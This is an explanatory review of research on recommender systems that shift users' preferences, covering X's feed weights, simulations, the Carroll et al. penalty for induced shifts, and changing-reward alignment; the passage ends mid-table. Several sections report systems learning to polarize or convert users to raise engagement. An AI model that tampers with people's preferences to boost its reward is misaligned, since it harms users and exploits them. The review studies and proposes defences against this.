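# Methods for limiting preference manipulation by recommender systems

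## Why might a recommender change what people want?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query, so it can show readers a news story they did not know to look for, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. Recommenders fill the feeds of social networks, the home screens of streaming services and the product pages of online shops. Many of them choose items by predicting engagement, which is what a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, sharing, commenting or watching to the end.

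What people read and watch also affects what they like and believe, so a system that selects for engagement influences, over months of use, the preferences that produce that engagement. This influence is called preference manipulation when it changes what people want in a way that raises the system's own score and that those people would not endorse. Whether deployed systems do this is less certain than public discussion suggests.

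### How a feed is ranked

The software first gathers candidate items, then predicts how the user would respond to each, then combines the predictions into one number and sorts by it. The social network X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually clear view of this. In August 2026 it released the code that ranks its main feed, including the parameters that weight each signal, as Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* describes. According to X, the candidates come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from a global pool of posts, and a single model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with each post. The score is a weighted sum:

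score(u,i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u,i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, fₖ is the predicted probability that this user will take action k on this item, and wₖ is the weight the company gives that action. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's reading of the August code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, where Mick tracks the releases, lists a weight of −43.2 in August for a tap on "not interested". With these weights and invented probabilities, three posts would score as follows.

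| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | Not interested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.247 |
| Angry political post | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.397 |
| Guide to filing taxes | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.297 |

The political post ranks first and the photo last, although the user is about four times as likely to like the photo. Replies determine this order because they add 0.45 (0.09 × 5) to the political post's score, more than everything else in its row. The user is also four times as likely to dismiss the political post as either of the others, but the penalty for that (0.17) is too small to change the order.

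The real system makes about sixty such predictions for each post and then adjusts the sums. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. The weights also change. In a later release, Mick found a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". These numbers are the company's working definition of a good feed, and some definition is unavoidable. Stray and colleagues ask what a social media feed should maximize if not engagement.

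### Behaviour and preference

Using predicted clicks to measure what someone wants relies on revealed preference, the preference an observer infers from a person's behaviour. A stated preference is one the person expresses when asked or writes down as an instruction. A reflectively endorsed preference is one the person would stand by after informed thought.

People often look at things they don't want more of. Drivers slow down to look at a crash, for example, without wanting more crashes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* makes a similar comparison in discussing an earlier version of the formula, which apparently left out passive signals such as pausing over a post. The institute approved of leaving them out, arguing that rewarding such signals amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at. The 2026 code lightly rewards them, at 0.004 for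 each predicted second of viewing.

Stated preferences also have problems. Stray and colleagues give the example of a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. Research indicates that such videos harm people with eating disorders. The request is sincere, but a platform that grants it may act against what the user would want on reflection.

A platform that misreads users' preferences from their behaviour can serve them poorly even if those preferences never change. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues modelled a platform that tries to serve its users but observes only their engagement. According to a summary in Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath's *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2025), users of such a platform get minimal benefit when the algorithm treats engagement as a proxy for benefit. A system that changes preferences raises a further difficulty, because its users may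 then be perfectly satisfied by every measure the platform has.

### What planning ahead adds

A myopic system is one whose designers optimize it only for the immediate response: show the item with the best score now, then do the same again. The alternative is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward in total. A recommender of this kind maximizes

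r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the engagement at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later engagement counts. At γ = 0 the system is myopic. Platforms have a commercial reason to want more foresight than that, since a user who returns next month is worth more than one extra click today. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, cite published work from Facebook as evidence that large platforms had already begun to adopt these methods.

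The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a recommender that plans ahead can raise its future reward either by finding better items for the user or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to get. Nothing in its objective favours finding better items.

Suppose a user clicks on cookery videos with a fixed probability of 0.4. The user initially clicks on videos about a certain conspiracy theory with probability 0.2, but acquires a taste for the subject after seeing two of them, which raises the probability to 0.7. Over ten recommendations, a myopic system that knows the current probabilities shows cookery every time and expects 4 clicks. A system that plans over all ten shows the conspiracy videos from the start and expects 2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.7 = 6. If the sequence never ends, the conspiracy videos yield more expected discounted clicks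 whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.63, which requires only moderate foresight.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering and formalize it with a causal diagram of the recommendation problem. Arrows run from the system's choices to the recorded state, such as recent clicks, and from there to the reward. The diagram also includes the user's actual interests, which the system never observes directly. Recommendations affect those interests, and the interests affect later clicks, which creates a second path from choice to reward. The designers want the system to earn reward through better matches, but a click earns the same reward whichever path produced it.

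Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to test whether a learning algorithm would find the second path. Five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, each received 30 political articles from a left, centrist or right source. The strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. Prompted by research on polarization, they added a rule that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans keener on articles from their own. They then trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Q-learning, to maximize clicks.

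The trained system showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which allowed it to identify their leaning. It then switched mostly to right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on far more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whom the rule did not affect, got centrist articles. The same pattern appeared with users who were not included in training.

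Simple Q-learning of this kind provably converges on the best available policy, so the result mainly confirms that tampering increased reward in a simulation designed so that users' preferences could be changed. It is more troubling that repeated training runs kept arriving at the polarizing strategy even though a crude alternative earned similar rewards. That alternative recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the environment as highly abstracted, and they did not test the deep-learning versions that companies would use.

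### Influence, incentive, manipulation

A recommender influences a user whenever its recommendations change the user's preferences. A listener who discovers a favourite album through a music service has been influenced, and few people would object. A system has an influence incentive when it scores higher by changing the user's preferences than by leaving them unchanged. In the conspiracy example, the system has this incentive as soon as it plans ahead.

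A recommender can change what users want even if it has no incentive to do so. Lankireddy and colleagues analysed a recommender built on the assumption that users' tastes are fixed, so it cannot plan to change them. In their model, users still drift towards whatever the system shows. The more heavily the algorithm favours its current best guess over trying other items, the more it can polarize users' preferences, creating a filter bubble. Making the system myopic, a remedy examined in a later section, would not prevent this kind of drift.

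Published accounts differ on what counts as manipulation. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, a 2013 paper on anchoring by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, uses the word most loosely, in its title. Its evidence is that a system's output significantly changes people's ratings. By that usage, any sizeable effect counts as manipulation, whatever caused it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering requires more. Tampering is "learnable" when the system can affect the user's interests and would gain reward by doing so. A system "exploits" it when, in at least one situation, the trained system recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences. This comparison is precise and can be run in a simulation, but it seems to count too much as exploitation. A myopic system trained on people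 whose tastes have drifted will make different predictions, and hence different recommendations, from one trained on people whose tastes stayed the same, even though it gains nothing from the drift. The definition also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If the conspiracy videos were replaced with jazz and the probabilities stayed the same, a system that gradually cultivated a love of jazz would also count as exploiting user tampering.

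In 2022, Matija Franklin and colleagues sorted preference changes into types and asked which are ethically permissible. A definition of manipulation needs some ethical judgment of this kind to distinguish developing a taste for jazz from coming to believe a conspiracy theory, which is why it matters whether the user endorses the change. However, endorsement is much harder to measure than reward, and a sufficiently thorough change in preferences may itself lead the user to endorse it.

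### How strong is the evidence?

The best-known laboratory evidence comes from experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues. In the first, people watched a television episode and rated it out of five. Just before watching, some of them saw an invented prediction of how much they would like it. Those who saw a prediction of 4.5 stars gave the episode 3.48 on average, those who saw 1.5 gave it 2.78, and a control group with no prediction gave it 3.22. The gap between the high and low groups is substantial, at about 0.7 of a standard deviation. When the experimenters described the system as still in its test phase, the averages were 3.08 and 2.83, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

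The second experiment used a working recommender and shifted its true predictions up or down by 1.5 stars. Ratings were 0.40 stars above the true prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star of distortion moved their ratings by about 0.35 stars.

It is doubtful that this is a change in preference. In the first experiment, the effect was the same whether people saw the prediction before or after the episode. A number shown afterward cannot have changed the experience of watching, so the effect probably arises when people decide what rating to give. But displayed recommendations influence how much people are willing to pay as well as their ratings, according to ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*. The system also uses the distorted ratings as data about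 taste when it makes its next predictions.

Field studies, by contrast, observe people under realistic exposure but rarely measure their tastes directly. Tien Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 that people receiving film recommendations were offered a narrower range of films over time, and that those who followed the recommendations had a good experience. These findings are equally consistent with people's tastes narrowing and with the system getting better at finding what they had liked all along.

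The strongest recent field evidence concerns political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, the switch made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect.

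A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found that people on X's algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. If influence persists in that way, experiments that remove the algorithm, like the 2020 one, are a poor test of whether it had already influenced people.

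The X result also calls for caution. The effect comes from roughly 1,200 people who had earlier opted out of the default feed and may not be typical. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, but a changed view of a foreign president may not be the same kind of thing as a changed taste in videos. The experiment also does not show that the change in views benefited the system. Engagement and attitudes both changed, but the algorithm also promoted conservative posts, and that alone could have shifted opinion even if the shift did nothing for the system.

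There is good evidence that recommendations influence what people report, and some evidence that a deployed feed changes political attitudes. But researchers have shown the incentive to change preferences mostly in theory and in simulation. To tell whether a live platform acts on this incentive, an outsider would need to know what the system optimizes over the long run and how its users' preferences would have developed under a different policy. Platforms seldom disclose what their systems optimize, and nobody can directly observe how preferences would have developed, though Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this can be estimated.

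## Can a recommender's effect on preferences be estimated and penalized before it is launched?

The usual way to test a new recommender is to run it on some users and compare them with everyone else. A recommender that manipulates preferences would harm those users during the test, and their earlier tastes may not return when it ends. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed testing on simulated users first. Their method predicts how preferences would develop under a policy the platform has never deployed. It then trains a recommender with a penalty for moving preferences away from a course the designers trust.

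In earlier simulations of such effects, researchers usually wrote their own rule for how tastes change, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did for their partisan readers, and the outcome depends heavily on that rule. Some later work still uses a hand-written rule. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), for example, gives each user a fixed predisposition and uses a formula for how consumption pulls the user away from it. Carroll and colleagues instead learn the rule from records of what a platform showed its users and what those users chose.

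### Inferring preferences from choices

The method represents each item as a vector x, a list of numbers describing its content, and the user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ of the same length. The item's value to the user is the dot product xᵀuₜ. In the experiments, items and preferences are vectors of length 1 in two dimensions, so the value is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Carroll and colleagues call this value engagement, but the platform sees only the set of items on offer, called the slate, and the user's choice from it.

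Getting from choices to preferences requires a choice model, an assumption about how people choose given what they like. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model:

P(user chooses x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β xᵀuₜ)

β sets how reliably the user picks the better match. If a user's preferences point to 0° and the slate is split evenly between an item at 0° (value 1) and an item at 90° (value 0), the user picks the 0° item 73% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 4.

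Carroll and colleagues then train a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, on past slates and choices. From a user's history, it predicts a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. Nobody can check this distribution against the true preferences, so the training procedure uses the choice model to convert it into a prediction of the user's next choice and compares that prediction with the user's actual choice. To predict well, the network has to learn how preferences change in response to slates.

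The trained network can then simulate a policy that nobody has run:

1. The network estimates the user's next preferences from the history so far.
2. The new policy selects a slate, given the same history.
3. The choice model assigns a probability to each item, and the program draws one at random as the user's choice.
4. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history and returns to step 1.

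Averaging over many such runs gives the expected distribution of preferences at each future step.

This procedure starts from users whom the current recommender has already influenced. A platform may also want to know how the same users' preferences would have developed under a different policy from the beginning. To estimate this, Carroll and colleagues train one network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, and another to simulate how those preferences would then develop under the different policy. Penalized training needs this counterfactual estimate because the penalty compares the user under the new recommender with the same user under a harmless one.

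### From a shift to a penalty

It is hard to say in general which preference changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid the question by picking changes that seem unlikely to do harm, which they call safe shifts, and treating large departures from them as suspect. They use two baselines. The first keeps the user's preferences at their initial values. The second, which they call natural preference shifts, is how the user's preferences would change with a recommender that picks at random, which approximates having no recommender. The next section discusses whether either baseline deserves this trust.

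Write vₜ for the user's preferences under the chosen baseline. The distance between the actual course and the baseline is

D = Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀvₜ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the policy being tested and E denotes the expected value. D is large when users pick items that they value now but would not have valued otherwise.

Suppose a user's preferences have drifted from 0° to 60°, and the user picks a recommended item at 60°. The item is worth 1 under the user's current preferences but only 0.5 (the cosine of 60°) under the initial ones, so this step adds 0.5 to the distance from the initial preferences. If the same user's preferences would have been at 20° under a random recommender, the item is worth 0.77 (the cosine of 40°) under those preferences, and the step adds 0.23 to the distance from them.

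Penalized training subtracts both distances, each with its own weight, from the engagement total. Each distance contains the engagement term, so the expression can be rearranged and rescaled into a sum of three values:

Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ + ν₁ xₜᵀu₀ + ν₂ xₜᵀuₜʳⁿᵈ]

Here u₀ is the user's initial preferences, uₜʳⁿᵈ is the preferences under the random recommender, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights, which Carroll and colleagues both set to 1. The step above then scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.77 = 2.27. If the recommender had left the user at 0° and shown an item at 0°, the step would have scored 1 + 1 + 0.94 = 2.94. A system that counts only engagement scores both steps 1, so it would choose the drift if that raised later engagement even slightly.

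D depends on the items as well as the preferences, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the drifted user picks an item at 30° instead, that item is worth 0.87 under both the initial and the current preferences. D is then zero for that step, although the user's preferences have moved by 60°. The penalty therefore discourages catering to changed tastes more directly than it discourages changing them. This matters less than it might in the experiments, because users there adapt their tastes to what the feed contains. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures of distance could easily replace theirs.

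### The simulated test

Experimenters can look up preferences only for simulated users, so Carroll and colleagues built a second simulation to stand in for reality. Its users follow a model adapted from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues in which people choose their preferences. They tend to adopt tastes that suit what they expect to see, but they also give weight to their current tastes. They expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, so a recommender can shift their tastes by filling the feed with one kind of item.

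The users' preferences start at around 130° on the circle. Carroll and colleagues made choices more consistent in two regions, with the consistency parameter β peaking at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°. Users whose tastes lie near 270° almost always pick the items that suit them best, so they generate the most engagement. With a random recommender, users mostly drift towards 80°, but a system that maximizes long-term engagement has an incentive to move them towards 270°.

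Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each, then trained the user models on 7,500 and checked them on the rest. On histories from the same mix of policies, the network predicted users' next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation using the true dynamics. It also predicted the general drift under a random recommender, a policy not in the training data. It did somewhat worse at the counterfactual task, which penalized training relies on.

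They then trained recommenders with and without the penalty. In the next table, each system trained directly on the "real" simulated users, and the scores use those users' true preferences. Each score is the total per session, averaged over 1,000 simulated sessions.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
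| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty earned the most engagement by concentrating users' preferences in one region, far from where they began. Its score of −0.08 means that the items users picked would have had about zero value, on balance, to the same users with their original preferences. For example, an item at 270° is worth −0.77 to someone whose preferences still point to 130°. The myopic system caused a weaker shift in the same direction, although it could not plan one. With the penalty, reinforcement learning kept users' preferences much closer to both baselines.

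The penalty reduces engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the level of the ordinary myopic system. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but few companies would agree. It would presumably vary with the weights, but they report results only for equal weights.

The penalized systems were rewarded in training for the sum in the last column, so their high scores show that the training worked but don't show that the sum measures what is good for users. As evidence that it does, Carroll and colleagues rely on plots of how preferences moved, in which the unpenalized system's effect looks worrying. That is a judgment by eye, though it is hard to disagree with in this case.

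A real platform could not directly observe its users' preferences or safely train an unfinished system on those users. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment using the learned user model both to train recommenders and to score them. The next table compares the true sums with the estimates for the reinforcement learning systems.

| Recommender | Trained on | True sum | Estimated sum |
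|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | True users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| With penalty | True users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized system trained on the learned model scored 15.52, only slightly below the 16.05 scored by the one trained on true users. However, the estimated scores were much too high for the unpenalized systems, though nearly right for the penalized ones. The estimate for the worst system in the table was more than twice its actual score. One likely reason is that a manipulative policy leads users into situations that are rare in past data, so the model has few examples to learn from.

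The estimates still put both penalized systems far ahead of both unpenalized ones, and Carroll and colleagues stress this ordering. However, the estimates reverse the order of the two penalized systems. A platform could therefore have used the estimates to choose between candidates, but not safely to check whether a system met a minimum score, since a system with a true score of 3.36 would have passed a threshold of 7.

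### What the estimates depend on

The method needs a correct choice model, because the same behaviour can imply different preferences under different models. For example, a user whose taste lies somewhere between 0° and 90° might pick an item at 0° over one at 90° in 73% of cases. If β is 1, the user's preferences point to 0°, but if β is 4, they point to about 35°. In the simulation, where all preferences are equally strong, observing the user with many different slates would help to tell these cases apart. Real people's preferences also differ in strength, so someone with mild preferences who chooses consistently can leave the same record as someone with strong preferences who chooses erratically.

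Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong model by giving the network incorrect values of β. Its estimates of preferences stayed close to those of the exact calculation, but both these estimates and its predictions of choices got worse as the error in β grew. Because a platform can observe choices, it could compare candidate models by how well they predict them. The test was mild, however, because the logit formula was still correct and Carroll and colleagues did not train a penalized recommender with the wrong β. Their simulated users also have to pick something from every slate, whereas people scroll past most of what they see. Adding a "choose nothing" option would fix that problem.

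Telling whether a user's tastes have changed requires some estimate of preferences, and hence a choice model, because behaviour also changes whenever the menu changes. A user whose feed contains only football will click on football, whether or not they have come to like it. Carroll and colleagues consider the seemingly simpler option of predicting behaviour, which is observable, and penalizing changes in that, but they point out that it would lose the underlying structure of preferences.

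The method also uses a narrow definition of preference. Carroll and colleagues describe a preference as a hidden quantity behind behaviour at a given moment, which is poorly suited to capturing long-term preferences. By this definition, a driver who slows down at a crash counts as preferring crashes. The initial preferences used as a baseline are of the same kind, so a recommender that stays close to them may preserve habits the user would like to lose.

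To predict the effect of a new policy, the network also needs data on how people respond to a wide range of slates. Carroll and colleagues expect that real platforms would have records from many diverse policies. Platforms do try many variants, but these mostly pursue similar goals, and a company has little reason to show people random items for long. The simulated data were better suited to the prediction task. In half of the histories, the recommender offered the full range of content 80% of the time, which closely resembles the random policy whose effects the network later had to predict. Carroll and colleagues chose this setup to represent a platform that had already deployed something similar to the safe policy.

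They also designed the environment to reward manipulation, as they acknowledge, and other settings might not. Large platforms do reward effects beyond the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that the image-sharing site Pinterest has deployed across several parts of its service. They cover deeper engagement within a session, signs of negative engagement, and the adoption of uses beyond a person's established interests. In live experiments, these rewards improved measures of engagement and retention. A reward for new interests could encourage welcome discoveries just as well as manipulation.

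### Users who train their feeds

The logit formula assumes that people pick an item because of what they think of it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people also consider how their actions will affect what the algorithm shows them next. The researchers built a music player, which each of the 657 people in the final sample used for two five-minute sessions. The songs were always random. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about how it worked.

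Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, while those who had heard about listening time rated 6.4. The songs came from the same pool, so the difference reflects beliefs about the algorithm rather than taste in music. In a separate comparison, the experimenters told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These participants gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped more songs within the first five seconds.

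Cen and colleagues have fairly good evidence that people weren't just doing what the instructions hinted at. Participants told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing, although their instructions never mentioned likes. The promise of recommendations also increased clicks on the player's other controls, which no instructions mentioned. It is less certain how far the result extends beyond a short session with an unfamiliar player, especially since most platforms don't tell people which signals count.

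A survey after the experiment suggests that the behaviour is common elsewhere. About 47% of participants described doing something similar on platforms they use. This figure is rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share varied widely between sessions. One participant gave a like to a Blink-182 song they hated, to get more punk. Others withhold likes from songs they enjoy so that similar ones won't take over their feed.

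Strategic behaviour by users is a serious difficulty for the estimation method, because it makes the link between choices and preferences depend on the policy. If a platform announces that it will count watch time instead of likes, for example, users might respond by liking half as many videos. A model that treats each like as evidence of taste would then estimate a large shift in preferences when none had occurred. The network might learn to allow for strategic behaviour under past policies, since its input includes each user's whole history. But the method is meant to predict responses to a policy that users have never encountered and have not yet formed beliefs about.

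A better choice model could include users' beliefs about how the algorithm responds to them. In Cen and colleagues' model, a strategic user maximizes total satisfaction over many steps, given these beliefs. Fitting the model would require knowing what each user believes, and those beliefs are sometimes wrong. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok users' viewing records, found evidence against the common belief that liking a video makes the next recommendations more similar to it. If someone likes a video because they believe this, the platform may not interpret the like as they intended, and the like is weak evidence of how much they enjoyed the video.

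However, strategic choices may sometimes be better evidence of preferences. A person who skips a tempting video because they don't want more like it may be showing a more considered preference than one who clicks. This makes preferences harder to estimate, because a click record doesn't show which choices were strategic.

### Tests on real data and simulated people

No published study appears to have tested the full method on real users' records. The nearest studies measure other things. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses a large set of Amazon book data to calculate "Barrier-to-Exit", a measure of how hard a recommender makes it for users to change their preferences. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) learns preference shifts from real datasets, including one of books, but Lankireddy and colleagues note that it deals mainly with shifts that have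 external causes. Outsiders can do little to fill the gap because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out, almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary. It adds that even with good estimates of a shift, people would still have to argue about whether it was harmful.

Many researchers have begun to simulate users with large language models. A language model can play a person with a history, a personality and moods, and can explain its choices, so researchers don't have to write a formula for how users choose. If these simulated users changed their minds as real people do, a platform could ask them what they want before and after exposing them to a new recommender.

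*SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) is one of the more thorough attempts to simulate a recommender's users. It infers an age, an occupation and a personality from a real person's ratings, then has a language model act as that person. The simulated user browses pages of recommendations, rates items and decides when to leave, and a memory of these experiences influences its later choices. When the real person had rated half of the films shown, the simulated users correctly classified 79% of the films as rated or unrated. When the person had rated only one in ten, they identified just 35% of the rated films.

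Bougie and Watanabe also had data from 55 live experiments on a food recommendation service. The number of pages visited by their simulated users correlated better with the real number than the numbers from two earlier simulators did. They then used the simulation to choose settings for the recommender. Real users visited an average of 3.87 pages with these settings, compared with 3.21 with the existing system and 3.26 with settings chosen using a standard offline accuracy measure.

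These tests are evidence that simulated users can help predict engagement, but none of them measured changes in preference, so they don't show that simulated users can predict those changes. A simulator that predicts only engagement could make matters worse by helping a company find the most engaging policy without showing how that policy affects people. Bougie and Watanabe warn that simulated users could be used to help manipulate preferences.

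Some studies use simulated people to look at long-term effects. In *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), the variety of videos dropped sharply within the first few rounds for users whose simulated personality guided their choices, and stayed low. Their satisfaction also fell, apart from a rebound in the final round that may have been a fluke. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) has simulated users with memories interact repeatedly with different types of recommender, to compare how much each narrows what users see. These comparisons are similar to what Carroll and colleagues had in mind, but they are informative only if the simulated users respond to a narrow feed as people would.

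Recent checks give reason to doubt that simulated users respond as real people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 real people on tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were easier to serve and gave uniformly positive feedback, while the real people expressed dissatisfaction when they had cause to. These were not recommendation tasks, but a similar bias would be especially damaging when testing a recommender, because simulated users who are happy with everything cannot show that it has made people easier to please.

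Simulators built for recommendation can have a subtler fault. Their designers often set a user's tastes and activity level separately, and activity level should affect only how long the user browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that it also changed which items simulated users engaged with, and that this distorted their satisfaction scores. In a test for preference shifts, such a change could look like an effect of the recommender.

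The most relevant check is whether simulated users respond to an intervention as real people would. Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, tested three language models on 11 psychological interventions related to climate change. The models reproduced people's attitudes fairly well but did not reliably predict how the interventions would change them. Estimating a recommender's influence is the same type of problem, but probably harder, because a recommender acts over months and adapts to each person. Simulated users that seem lifelike may still fail such a test. Another language model gave Bougie and Watanabe's simulated users high scores for seeming human, but *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that even human judges mistake fluent language for realistic behaviour.

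Platforms already hold data that could test both kinds of simulator more fairly. A company that has randomly assigned users to several ranking policies could train a simulator on data from all but one of them, then check its predictions for the remaining policy. This would test predictions of behaviour, as Carroll and colleagues recommend. To test predictions about what people think or want, the company would also have to ask them. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues has roughly the right design, and there would be some reason to trust a simulator that could predict its results without being trained on them.

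## Which changes in preference should count as safe?

A penalty on preference shifts needs a baseline, and both baselines in the previous section are contestable. Measuring from a user's initial preferences counts everything the user learns afterwards as a departure. Measuring from what would happen under a random recommender allows some change, but a random sample of a catalogue isn't neutral, because creators tend to upload what the existing algorithm rewards.

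A platform could instead use a chronological feed as the baseline, since some people actually use one. But such a feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, and the algorithm can influence whom people follow, as Gauthier and colleagues found in an experiment on X. More data would not settle the choice of baseline, because that choice is partly a judgment about which influences on a person are acceptable.

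### One person, two sets of preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a problem in which a system acts repeatedly. It consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. Their extension, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the user's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the user judges the system's actions, such as tastes, beliefs or moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the user's cognitive state. The same person may therefore score the same action differently at different times, and the mathematics doesn't determine which score counts.

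In the main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob originally scores conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. After one exposure, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing him conspiracy theories, he returns to his original state. The totals over ten steps are as follows.

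| What the system does | Original Bob's score | Converted Bob's score | Score by Bob's preferences at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows conspiracy theories | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Never shows them | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |

A recommender that maximizes long-term engagement in effect uses the last column, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Converting Bob results in a loss of 100 at first and a gain of 100 at every later step, so it produces a net gain if the system plans over three or more steps, but not over two. A later section covers the effects of shorter planning.

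A defender of the last column could reply that if the scores are right, converting Bob is better, because he gains more afterwards than he loses at first. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the two Bobs' scores are on a common scale. One might want original Bob to object more strongly when more steps are at stake, so that the later gains don't outweigh his objection. But then converted Bob could raise his scores in response, and the two could keep escalating forever. The answer is persuasive, and it helps explain the appeal of objectives that rely on a single set of preferences and so avoid the comparison.

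### Lock-in and the unhappy poet

Scoring everything by the preferences the user had at the start prevents some manipulation, but it can also entrench those preferences. If Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the system won't try to convert him. But if he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him, and if he loses interest, its best strategy is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him in the same state, he will express the same preferences again.

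Lock-in can also prevent people from discovering new tastes. In another of their thought experiments, a robot and a person cook together in a video game. The person likes delivering finished soups and doesn't like handling onions, but would come to enjoy handling them with experience. A robot that maximizes how well the person's initial preferences are satisfied has an incentive to keep them away from the onions, even when using one would improve the team's score.

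A system scored by a user's initial preferences may still change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing to become one, but an AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. An assistant that maximizes his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, although he now gives every step of that life a score of −10.

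They compare eight objectives in all, most of which resemble those of existing systems or proposals. In this table, "inaction" means what would happen if the system did nothing.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Changes it permits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each step | Any that pay off over the whole period | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Any that the user ends up approving | Converts Bob even in a single step |
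| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Those that serve the user's original goals | Causes lock-in; makes Derek a poet |
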